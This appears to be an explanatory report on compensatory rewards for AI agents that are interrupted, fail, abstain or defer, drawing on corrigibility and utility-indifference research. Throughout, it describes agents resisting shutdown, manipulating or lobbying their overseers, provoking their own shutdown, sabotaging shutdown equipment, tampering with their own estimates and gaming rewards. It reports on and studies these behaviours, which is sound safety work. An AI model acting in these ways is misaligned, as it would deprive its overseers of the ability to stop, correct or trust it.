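# Paying AI agents for interruption, failure, abstention or deferral, and the incentives this creates

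## What a compensatory reward is and when an agent would seek it

A compensatory reward is an amount that a designer adds to an AI agent's score to make up for what the agent loses when an event disrupts its task. This report covers four such events: a person stops the agent, the agent reports that it has failed, it declines to answer a question, or it hands a decision to a human or another expert. People generally want these events to happen at the right moments, but an agent that learns from its score has an incentive to avoid them, because each usually leaves it with a lower score than carrying on would.

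The idea of a compensatory reward comes from research on how to switch off capable AI systems. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) traces it to a 2010 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in which the agent receives a "finely tuned, compensatory reward" with the shutdown instruction. The tuning matters because the agent does better by resisting shutdown if the reward is too small, and by provoking shutdown if it is too large. The event that triggers the payment is called the compensated event. Payment seeking means causing that event, or choosing it without good grounds, because it pays more than the task.

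### Reward, value and two ways of learning

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for a policy with a high total reward.

The total usually discounts future rewards. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step of waiting multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy notes that a discount factor of 0.99 amounts to assuming a 1 per cent chance that the interaction ends at each step. So an agent that discounts already allows for an early end, in a sense, but it earns nothing when that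 end comes.

The value of a situation is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The continuation value, V, matters most for compensation and is the total reward the agent expects if the compensated event does not occur.

*Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing* (2022) divides learning methods into two broad kinds, value-based and policy-based. A value-based method estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-based method adjusts the policy directly. The most common version, policy gradient, lets the agent make many attempts, then raises the probability of the actions it took in high-reward attempts and lowers the probability of those it took in low-reward ones. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) summarize this as "more of the good stuff, less of the bad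 stuff". Developers who apply reinforcement learning to large language models mostly use methods of this kind.

Some problems need only a simpler model. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, the agent repeatedly faces the same sort of choice, and its choice affects its immediate reward but not the situations it meets later. Murphy's example is a system that picks an advertisement for each web page and earns reward when the reader clicks. A language model that must either answer a question or decline it faces roughly this kind of problem, so V is the expected score for answering. Interruption, however, takes away the agent's future rewards, so V has to account for every later step.

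### Why an unpaid agent avoids all four events

A standard example of interruption is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and turns it into a small game. The agent gets a reward for finishing the task and 0 if it is shut down, and disabling the off-switch reduces its reward by less than the task is worth. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and disabling the switch subtracts 1. If the robot expects a human to stop it and cannot simply ignore the order, it gets 0 by leaving the switch alone and 9 by disabling it.

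Language models have behaved in ways that fit this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad is not convinced, with some reason. The models had been told to finish the task and had no sign that the shutdown was anything but an obstacle. When DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions, rather than lost reward, could explain much of the original result.

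Simple arithmetic explains the incentives in the other three events. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for every parcel it marks as delivered and 0 for every parcel it reports as lost. If half of the customers with missing parcels complain, and a complaint takes the 10 away, the robot earns 5 on average by marking a lost parcel as delivered and 0 by reporting the loss. A school test creates the same incentive to guess when each question has four options, a right answer earns one mark, and a wrong answer or a blank earns none. A blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank.

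The reason an agent might not ask for help is a little less obvious. A program that settles insurance claims might receive a reward of 1 for each claim it decides correctly and nothing for claims it passes to a clerk. On a hard claim, the program has a 30% chance of being right and the clerk has a 95% chance, so the company would much prefer that the clerk decide. But the program gets no reward when the clerk is right, so its expected reward is 0.3 if it keeps the claim and 0 if it passes it on.

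In each case the event that the designer would welcome brings a zero, and the obvious repair is to put a larger number there.

### When the payment is worth seeking

Let b be the payment and k the cost to the agent of making the compensated event happen, in effort, time or risk of a penalty. An agent that causes the event collects b − k. An agent that gets on with its task expects V. Seeking therefore pays when

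b − k > V.

A compensatory reward b that is too small gives the agent a reason to resist being stopped. If a human is about to stop the agent and the agent can prevent this at a loss of d, resisting brings V − d and complying brings b, so the agent does better by resisting when V − d > b. When b is anywhere from V − d to V + k, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the stop.

Suppose the coffee robot gets V = 10 for fetching the coffee, but loses 1 if it blocks the stop button and 2 if it presses the button itself. A compensatory reward of 4 is too low, because the robot gets 9 by blocking the button and only 4 by accepting the stop. A reward of 15 is too high, because the robot gets 13 by pressing the button itself and only 10 by fetching the coffee. With a reward of 10, the robot gets 9 by blocking the button and 8 by pressing it, both less than the 10 it gets by leaving the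 button alone.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general form of this. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Even if an action otherwise leaves the agent worse off, the agent will prefer it if it makes a press less likely and the reward for a press is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and the reward is high enough. They also describe the worst result of setting the reward too high, in which an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its alarmed programmers press it.

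Most real agents could only change the probability of the event. An action that raises this probability by δ has an expected gain of δ(b − V), and it is worth taking when that gain exceeds the reward the agent loses by taking it. If b is 15, V is 10 and the agent loses 2 by acting, raising the chance of a stop by 20 percentage points gains only 1, which is too little, while raising it by 50 points gains 2.5, which is enough.

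Whether an agent seeks a compensatory reward depends heavily on k, and designers sometimes rely on k to discourage it. In the grid world of *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated robot can reach its own "big red button", and an interruption can raise the value that the robot has learned for the place where it was standing. The paper predicts that the robot will not interrupt itself, because the penalty for walking to the button outweighs this gain if each step is penalized and the button is far enough away. That reasoning is fair for a robot on a grid, but a software agent that can end its own session with a single command has a k close to zero, so any payment above V is enough to make it seek interruption.

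Too large a reward for shutting down also wastes agents that work properly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a game in which a machine has the right reward function nine times in ten and a faulty one otherwise, and can bypass its shutdown button. To prevent this, the designer gives the machine a large reward for shutting down. The faulty machine then shuts down when told to, but so does the sound one. Since the human gains nothing from a machine that is off, the human's expected payoff is zero. In a version where shutdown is hard-wired and the machine cannot bypass the button, the expected payoff is 0.9.

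V also changes over time. If the payment is fixed at 5, the coffee robot will resist being stopped at the outset, when V is 10. Once it has spilled the coffee and V has dropped to 1, pressing its own button brings it 3, so it should press. For this reason, *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) bases the payment on the agent's own estimates, setting it to the difference between what the agent expected before the change and what it expects after.

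The condition counts only reward, but an agent might have other preferences. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent likewise prevents the press if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and causes the press if it prefers its prospects afterwards. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows and not about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that did mind tampering would in effect face a higher k and a higher d.

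### What the best policy would do and what training produces

The discussion so far covers what an agent with the best possible policy would do under a given reward. A learning algorithm may produce a different policy, which could seek the compensatory reward more or less than the best policy would.

An agent may fail to find a payment that is available to it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that when a model's outputs either display a trait or do not, one training update changes the average level of the trait by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes natural selection. Consider a learner that reweights its actions in proportion to their reward, where seeking the payment nets 13 and the task brings 10. If it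 already seeks the payment half of the time, one update raises that share to about 57%. If it seeks the payment once in a hundred attempts, the share rises to 1.3%. If it never does, the share stays at zero, however large the payment. Soubki and colleagues note the same limit in their simulations, where a trait that no available action displays can neither rise nor fall.

The opposite failure is at least as worrying for a designer. Suppose a robot would get a reward of 10 from its task once trained, but gets only 2 as a beginner and 5 for stopping at once. The best policy is to do the task. But learning is driven by the V the agent can reach now, so the beginner finds that stopping beats working, and training makes it stop more often. With less practice, the robot may never become good enough to learn that the task gives more reward.

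Behaviour can also spread during training without being directly rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that included a hint from a user. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. Their equation closely tracked the change in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints, which was not part of the reward. A habit of stopping or declining could presumably spread the same way if it happened to appear in high-scoring outputs.

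Researchers also disagree about whether training produces agents that pursue reward as such. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and argues that policy-gradient training need not produce one. Critics reply that such training can still produce a network that plans for reward internally. *Physics of RL* takes a middle position. It argues that a model can score highly without ever representing reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training task, but that in its toy model more varied training makes explicit reward-seeking more likely. That result assumes that thinking about reward gives some advantage in skill on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Most of the debate about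 why traits spread in training is still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring the training pressures involved, so that researchers can test the rival arguments.

An agent with only habits will seek compensatory payments that it has collected before, but a real reward-seeker might seek one as soon as it learns that the payment exists.

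Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project on one model, so it hardly refutes the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

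### Taking the payment too readily

An agent can also collect compensatory rewards too often without manipulating anyone. Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for declining, and it has a 70% chance of being right. It should answer, because its expected score for answering is 0.7. It may still decline because it underrates itself and acts as though its chance were 50%, or because it has picked up a general habit of declining. A robot that halts whenever somebody walks past its stop button has much the same fault.

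An agent that declines because it misjudges its own chances can look just like one that seeks the payment, because both reduce coverage, the share of cases the agent handles itself. A smaller payment should help if the agent weighs its score accurately and declines too often because the payment is too high. If it misjudges its chances, it needs better estimates of them, and a smaller payment may only make it go back to guessing.

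The usual payment and the feared side effect depend on the event:

| Compensated event | Usual payment | Feared side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Roughly the reward the agent expected from carrying on | The agent provokes its own shutdown |
| Failure report | A bonus for an accurate admission | The agent fails on purpose, or admits to failures that never happened |
| Abstention | A score between those for a right and a wrong answer | The agent declines questions it could have answered |
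| Deferral | Credit for the expert's result, minus a charge for asking | The agent hands over cases it could have handled |

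## Setting the size of a payment for interruption

The natural payment for an interruption is whatever the agent would have earned by carrying on. With this "indifference payment", the agent expects the same total whether or not someone interrupts it, so it gains nothing by changing the odds of interruption. But designers rarely know how much a capable agent expects to earn, and they may not fully understand what it is trying to achieve.

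*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed a way around this. In its scenario, a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. A capable system would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful betrayal, it would probably skip this step, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

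### Balancing the worlds with and without the interruption

Armstrong starts from a utility function u, which gives a number to every possible world, or complete course of events. Let X be an event such as the interruption. Worlds belong to the same group if they have the same history up to the moment when X either happens or doesn't. In a group E, E1 is the set of worlds where X happens, and E0 is the rest. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of these two sets, weighted by probability. Armstrong's new utility function v keeps u's values for the worlds in E0 and adds U(E0) − U(E1) to the value of every world in E1.

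Suppose that, given its history, a robot can expect 10 if nobody interrupts it. If somebody does, two outcomes are equally likely, worth 2 and 4, so the average is 3. The construction adds 7 to both outcomes, making them worth 9 and 11. The average is now 10, and the robot still prefers the better outcome.

The proof that the agent no longer cares how likely X is takes only a few lines. The average of v over E1 is

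U(E1) + U(E0) − U(E1) = U(E0),

which is also its average over E0. If X has probability p, the expected value of the whole group is

p · U(E0) + (1 − p) · U(E0) = U(E0),

and p has dropped out. News that arrives before X cannot upset the balance. The worlds in a group look identical until then, so any news rules out the whole group or none of it.

The designer must be able to edit u but doesn't need to understand it. Armstrong concedes that people could not sort the worlds themselves and that leaving the sorting to the AI could be dangerous. People could at least check the sorting roughly by comparing the averages with and without X, which should match for any broad set of histories they can tell apart.

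Armstrong would like X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability stays constant and partly to keep the agent from becoming certain that X will happen. If the agent were certain, U(E0) would be an average over impossible worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event riggable if the agent's actions can change its probability. A person's decision to press a stop button is clearly riggable, unlike a quantum measurement. A comment under the post *double indifference is better indifference* suggests connecting the two by having the button trigger a random draw that shuts the agent down except in one case in a billion. The draw then serves as X, and the agent plans as if that rare exception will occur.

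### How much error a fixed payment allows

In the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, the agent can influence the press directly, because it acts before the programmers decide as well as after. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

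1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

Thorstad drops the third requirement, the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Without that ban, a payment could still be too small, but the main objection to a large one would be that it wastes agents that work properly by giving them a reason to get themselves shut down.

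The simplest U follows U_N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, U assigns a fixed value c to shutting down and less to anything else. The earlier results about rewards that are too low or too high are Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues, which each establish a threshold for c. The agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if c is below the first threshold, or to cause a press if c is above the second.

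To see where the thresholds lie, suppose that the default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the programmers press it half of the time. The agent can also manipulate them, which lowers the value of the normal task to 9 and moves the probability of a press to either 0.1 or 0.9. Its expected totals are:

- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c if it leaves the programmers alone
- 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c if it discourages a press
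- 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c if it encourages one

Discouraging a press is best when c is below 7.75, and encouraging one is best when c is above 10.25. Between those values, the agent does best by leaving the programmers alone. One payment from each range shows the pattern:

| Payment | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage a press | Encourage a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | **8.8** | 7.2 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
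| 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 | **10.8** |

The safe band reaches 2.25 below the exact value of 10 but only 0.25 above it. In this model the cost of manipulation is subtracted from the reward for the normal task, so an agent that gets itself shut down mostly escapes it. Each edge lies χq/δ from the exact value, where χ is the cost of manipulation, δ is the change in the probability of a press, and q is the probability that the button stays unpressed after the manipulation. Here δ is 0.4, and q is 0.9 for the lower edge and 0.1 for the upper. If the cost of 1 also applied after a shutdown, the band would run from 7.5 to 12.5. A designer who relies on a penalty for tampering should therefore make sure it still applies after a shutdown.

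Manipulation that barely reduces the agent's payoff is a bigger problem. If it reduces the payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe band shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues show more generally that the smaller this reduction is, the closer the payment has to be to the exact value. Thornley's theorem, described earlier, covers the limiting case, where tampering doesn't reduce the payoff at all and only an exact match is safe. A more capable agent would presumably find ways to influence people that reduce its payoff less, so a payment that was safe for a weak agent might not be safe for its successor.

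Designers could try to deter interference by penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues doubt this would work, because a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent with perfect foresight that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 until the public bans petrol cars by pressing a button, and −2 after that. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tested seven rewards, from 0.5 to 3.5, for making an electric car after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was below 2 and for an earlier press when it was above 2. It did not lobby when the reward was 2, because an electric car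 after the ban then earned the same reward as a petrol car before it.

Trained agents respond less predictably to the size of a payment than an agent with the best policy would. Hudson tested fixed payments in two grid worlds. In the first, an agent earned 32 for reaching a goal, and on the way it crossed a tile that usually sent a shutdown signal. Hudson tried paying 2 and 128 for accepting the signal. For 128, an agent with the best policy would keep stepping back onto the tile until a signal came. The trained agents did not do this. With both shutdown tiles active, they accepted shutdown in 6% of runs for the small payment and 9% for the large one, compared with 6% for no payment. They had first practised on routes where they refused every signal, which may be why the large payment had so little effect.

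The second experiment did produce payment seeking. Agents earned a reward of 1 for each fruit they picked, but when they picked an unripe one under supervision, they were usually asked to accept an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. In the setting with plenty of fruit, agents accepted about 5% of updates when the payment for accepting was small and 96% when it was large. However, the agents offered the large payment often passed up a ripe fruit beside them to pick a supervised unripe one and be paid for the update.

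### Keeping the payment up to date

A fixed payment becomes the wrong size when the agent's prospects change, as it did for the coffee robot. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent wins the lottery. If the money raises the value of its normal task from 10 to 40, and manipulation costs 1 as in the first version of the example above, the safe band moves to between 37.75 and 40.25. A payment of 10 is then far too small to stop the agent from resisting.

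Soares and colleagues therefore replace the fixed payment with an adjusting term, f(a₁), that depends on the agent's first action, a₁. If nobody presses the button, U is still U_N. If somebody does, U is U_S + f(a₁). For the agent to be indifferent, both cases must have the same expected value after every first action:

E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁).

Rearranging gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

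The first part is a bonus that compensates the agent for what it could have achieved without the press, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to collect under U_S, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

In the worked example, suppose that U_S gives 4 for shutting down. After the default action, f is 10 − 4 = 6, and the agent expects 10 whether or not the programmers press the button. After either kind of manipulation, f is 9 − 4 = 5, and the agent expects 9 in both cases. Manipulation therefore lowers the agent's expected utility by 1, regardless of how it affects the chance of a press. Even if the reduction were only 0.01, the agent would still be better off not manipulating.

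The definition avoids circularity even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which includes f. This is because f depends only on the first action, so when the agent chooses its second, f adds the same amount to every option and cannot change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever is best under U_S (Theorem 3). The agent always prefers the first action with the higher expected U_N given no press, so it will not accept even a small loss in that expectation just to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). It chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it believed that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5). If nobody does, it continues as an ordinary U_N-maximizer.

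Those results cover the first desideratum and, on one reading, the fifth. They do not settle the other three, because an agent that plans as if nobody will press the button may manage the news or neglect its shutdown equipment. The next section discusses these distortions. The calculation also grows with the task, since an agent that acts many times needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

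Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* observes that designers cannot set the payment in advance because they cannot foresee the best policies that the agent will find. If people instead choose the amount when the button is pressed, Holtman points out, the agent can lobby them over it. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the amount itself at that point. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent of this kind, which pursues one utility function before a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. This applies only to changes that its designers have programmed it to accept.

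### The general formula

Armstrong's 2017 post puts all of these payments into one formula. If an agent with reward function R0 and policy π0 is about to switch to reward function R1 and policy π1, the payment is

V(R0 | π0) − V(R1 | π1),

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward to come. For a shutdown that brings no further reward, the second term is zero and the payment equals the continuation value. If the agent expects more from its new task than from its old one, the payment is negative. It can also be zero, as it is for off-policy learners, whose value estimates do not depend on the policy they are following.

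Armstrong and O'Rourke show why the negative part matters. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human check, made 1% of the time, finds that it decided wrongly. It earns 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband. If the robot pursues both rewards together, it gives everyone a wristband, because it then earns 0.99 per visitor on average, compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly by looks.

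The remedy is to switch the robot from the wristband reward to the drinks reward and, at the switch, subtract from its total what it then expects to earn from drinks. That amount is 1 for a visitor with a wristband and 0 for one without. The robot now gains nothing from extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging by looks, and it still serves drinks afterwards.

The proof follows the same pattern as Armstrong's from 2010. Before the switch, the robot's expected total is the new reward, plus the best it could have done under the old reward, minus the new reward. The new reward cancels, so the robot does best by pursuing the old one. After the switch, the robot has already received the correction, so only the new reward is left to pursue.

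Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting the correction from its own code. To address this weakness, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small incentive to keep the correction.

### Whose estimate counts

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that all the calculations have to use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. Suppose an agent expects 10 from its task but would actually get 6. If a well-informed designer pays 6 for interruption, the agent expects to lose 4 and has a reason to resist. If the designer pays 10, the agent is indifferent, although the payment is more than the task was worth. An error in the agent's estimate doesn't harm its incentives as long as the same estimate guides its choices and sets its payment.

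When somebody else estimates the value, their error has to fit inside the safe band. In the worked example with manipulation at 0.1, the estimate could be at most 0.225 too low or 0.025 too high. Those margins, about 2% and 0.25%, seem far too tight for anyone estimating the prospects of a complicated agent.

It also matters when the agent's expected value is estimated. Carey considers a payment equal to what the agent expects once it has reached the place where humans can shut it down. If that is 10, and the agent could gain an extra 0.1 by going around that place and putting the button's hardware to another use, it would take the detour. The designer could instead base the payment on the most the agent could get by avoiding shutdown altogether, but then the agent is exactly indifferent and nothing determines what it will do. Carey also rejects letting the human break ties. The agent would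 be indifferent wherever it could affect its chance of being shut down, so the human would end up making most of its decisions.

Basing the payment on the agent's own estimate also gives the agent a reason to tamper with that estimate. In *Example of double indifference*, an agent's current goal gives it 1 if a coin lands heads, and its designers are about to replace that goal with one that gives it 1 for tails. The agent believes the coin is fair, so both goals are worth 0.5, the compensation is zero and the agent expects a total of 0.5. But if it first rewires itself to be certain of heads, the formula gives it 1 − 0 = 1 in compensation. By its present, sensible estimate, the new goal is still worth 0.5, so it would expect a total of 1.5. In a second version, the agent damages its judgement like this even though the damage will make it turn down a good bet later.

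The proposed fix is a second layer of compensation, which uses the agent's present estimator to cancel any extra payment the agent would gain by switching to another. The agent can still switch to a better estimator to make better decisions. *double indifference is better indifference* also notes that the second layer is unnecessary when the agent's present forecast always equals what it expects its later forecasts to be on average, because the agent then cannot expect to profit from changing estimators.

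Hudson's method also relies on the agent's own predictions but handles ties differently. Each action comes in two versions, one that refuses any update request and one that accepts it. Both versions are scored by how much the agent predicts it would earn in the long run if it took the action and refused, and the accepting version gets a small bonus. The agent tries to maximize only this immediate score. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

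In the first grid world, agents trained this way accepted shutdown in 89% of runs with both tiles active and in 92% with only the designated one active. The signal came only 90% of the time, so these rates are about as high as possible. The predictions came from a second output of the same neural network that chose the actions, and Hudson argues that this makes it reasonable to treat them as the agent's own beliefs. The method works only if the agent loses nothing by refusing an update and loses at least a little by preventing one in any other way. If the agent could disable the update channel without losing anything, the score would not discourage it from doing so.

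## What an exact indifference payment still distorts

The adjusting term from the last section makes an agent expect the same total whether or not somebody presses its shutdown button. The agent then plans as if nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how this can go wrong.

Suppose that U_N, the utility function for normal work, gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. If it only watches, the chance of heads given no press is one half, so it expects

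0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The chance of heads given no press is now 1, so it expects

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm. On tails, the arm shuts the agent down and the payment raises its total to 10, the amount it expects when nobody presses the button. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it makes the agent's bad luck coincide with the shutdown that triggers compensation. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticize decision rules that treat an action as good because it would be a sign of good things.

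In this example the arm does little harm, since tails was worth nothing. But the same reasoning makes the agent favor terrible gambles. Suppose one project is certain to be worth 6, and another has a 1% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. With an arm that presses the button after every failure, the agent values the second project at 10, so it chooses that project and shuts itself down 99 times in 100.

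The agent can also have a reason to prevent a press. If a device would press the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove the device. If people tend to shut the agent down after something it considers very good news, it has a reason to change those people. After bad news, an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm to provoke a press, as an overpaid agent might.

### Calculating the payment at the moment of the press

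The arm is worth building because the adjusting term depends only on what the agent did before the toss, so on tails the agent still receives a payment based on heads. If the agent calculated the payment after seeing the coin, it would get only what it could still expect, which is 0 on tails. Building the arm would then be worth 5, the same as watching.

Holtman tested this kind of payment in the simulated car factory. Without payment, the agent lobbied to delay the ban on petrol cars whenever it had any power to delay it. If each round of lobbying could delay the ban by at least one and a half time steps, the agent held it off for the factory's whole life of 25 steps. Holtman then paid the agent the difference between its old and new prospects, both calculated from the state of the factory when the public pressed the button. With this payment, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels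 of power tested.

Calculating the payment from one step earlier worked less well. One version double-counted the agent's last action before the press. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, those cars were worth 18 under the old reward and −18 under the new one, so the payment was 36 too high. Agents with enough lobbying power brought the ban forward to collect the overpayment sooner.

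Holtman also simulated a version of the arm, which pressed the button after the agent lost a gamble. The gamble would either double the agent's output for one step or reduce it to nothing. When the payment was based on the step before the press, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. When the payment was based on the moment of the press, the agent refused at 30% and 40% and accepted at 60% and 70%, as the odds alone would suggest. It was still indifferent to the arm pressing the button. Holtman proposes making such an arm take enough resources to build that the agent would rather gamble without one.

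Another loophole arises because the payment subtracts what an imagined agent, pursuing only the new reward, would earn after the ban. The real agent can raise its payment by building a device that detects the imagined agent and sabotages that agent's production of electric cars, which lowers the amount subtracted. The device never goes off in the real factory. In the simulation, the agent interrupted production to build the device and lobbied for an earlier ban. Holtman closes the loophole by making the imagined agent physically identical to the real one, so no device can tell them apart.

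### Equipment that matters only after a press

The adjusting term also removes any reason to keep the shutdown equipment working. Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues shows that the agent prefers whichever of two actions is better for the normal task if nobody presses the button, however small the gain and however much worse that action is for shutting down if somebody does.

In their example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey shutdown commands takes a little extra work, which lowers the value of the project from 10 to 9.99. If somebody presses the shutdown button, U_S, the utility function for shutting down, gives 4 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they don't.

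| Software | Value if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Adjusting term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown commands | 9.99 | 4 | 5.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores shutdown commands | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores shutdown commands. The adjusting term subtracts whatever the agent expects under U_S, so a large expected loss produces a large payment, which in effect fully compensates the agent for the damage. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix managing the news, but they consider this problem harder because it comes from the balancing itself.

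Calculating the payment at the moment of the press does not help here. In one of Holtman's simulations, the factory was going to lose its ability to make electric cars at step 10, and the agent could have prevented this by making one car fewer at step 3. It didn't, so after the ban on petrol cars it made electric cars for a few steps and then made nothing. In another simulation, the agent stopped work just before the ban to install an improvement for making petrol cars, and it never used the improvement.

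Holtman's fix is to apply a penalty of 10,000 before the press whenever the agent's prospects under the new reward fall below a minimum. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car and protected its equipment. The penalty does not depend on when the press comes, so it creates no reason to lobby. It also stopped the agent from building a second petrol-car line that nobody could shut down. But the penalty protects only what the new reward measures, which is finished cars, so a separate agent that made only engines could still ignore the ban.

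The same indifference can affect learning. *Learning values versus indifference* notes that an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal is also indifferent to how it learns that goal, so it has no reason to protect the learning process.

### Replacing events the agent can rig

Managing the news works only because the compensated event is riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can change its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two remedies that base the reward on unriggable events instead.

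In the concert example, half of the visitors are old enough to drink, and the robot judges a visitor's age correctly two times in three. The robot can rig the wristbands, though not a visitor's age, and it handed out too many wristbands to earn more from drinks later.

The *policy counterfactual* is what would have happened if the robot had followed some default policy. Suppose the default is to check everybody's identification. Under that policy, all the adults and none of the minors would have wristbands, so the robot now earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor. Handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the reward for serving drinks, and the robot goes back to judging by looks. It never has to follow the default policy, which would lose it 1 for each visitor it asked for identification.

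This method needs a suitable default policy and a model that can predict that policy's results. It also takes away people's direct control. Suppose the event is a press of a stop button and the default policy is to do nothing. If nobody would press the button on an idle machine, the agent carries on even when somebody actually presses it.

The *causal counterfactual* keeps that control by replacing the real event with similar events that the robot can't rig. A human checks 1% of visitors at random and corrects any wrong wristband. The robot's drinks reward now depends only on those visitors. It earns 1 for serving a visitor with valid identification and loses 1 for serving a visitor without it. A visitor who has a wristband after this step either passed the check or wasn't checked, so the robot can only gain by serving them. A visitor without a wristband either failed the check or wasn't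 checked, so the robot can only lose by serving them. The robot therefore still uses wristbands to decide whom to serve.

The robot gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. If it judges by looks, it earns 0.005 per visitor from drinks on average and loses about 0.0033 in penalties for wrong wristbands. Giving everyone a wristband raises the penalties to 0.005 and leaves its earnings from drinks unchanged.

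The agent must be unable to change the stand-ins' probabilities or become certain that none of them has happened, and each stand-in must become impossible once the event it represents becomes impossible. For a shutdown button, a designer could use the random draw described earlier, which causes one press in a billion to be ignored. But the agent would then plan for a world where somebody pressed the button and nothing happened. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out that people in such a world would behave oddly, and might try again or panic at the failure.

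### Causal indifference

Another approach changes how the agent reasons about the button, not the button itself. A comment under *double indifference is better indifference* describes an agent that adds, with fixed weights, its expected paperclip score given that a switch is set to paperclips and its expected staple score given that the switch is set to staples. The agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material and can then flip the switch from paperclips to staples.

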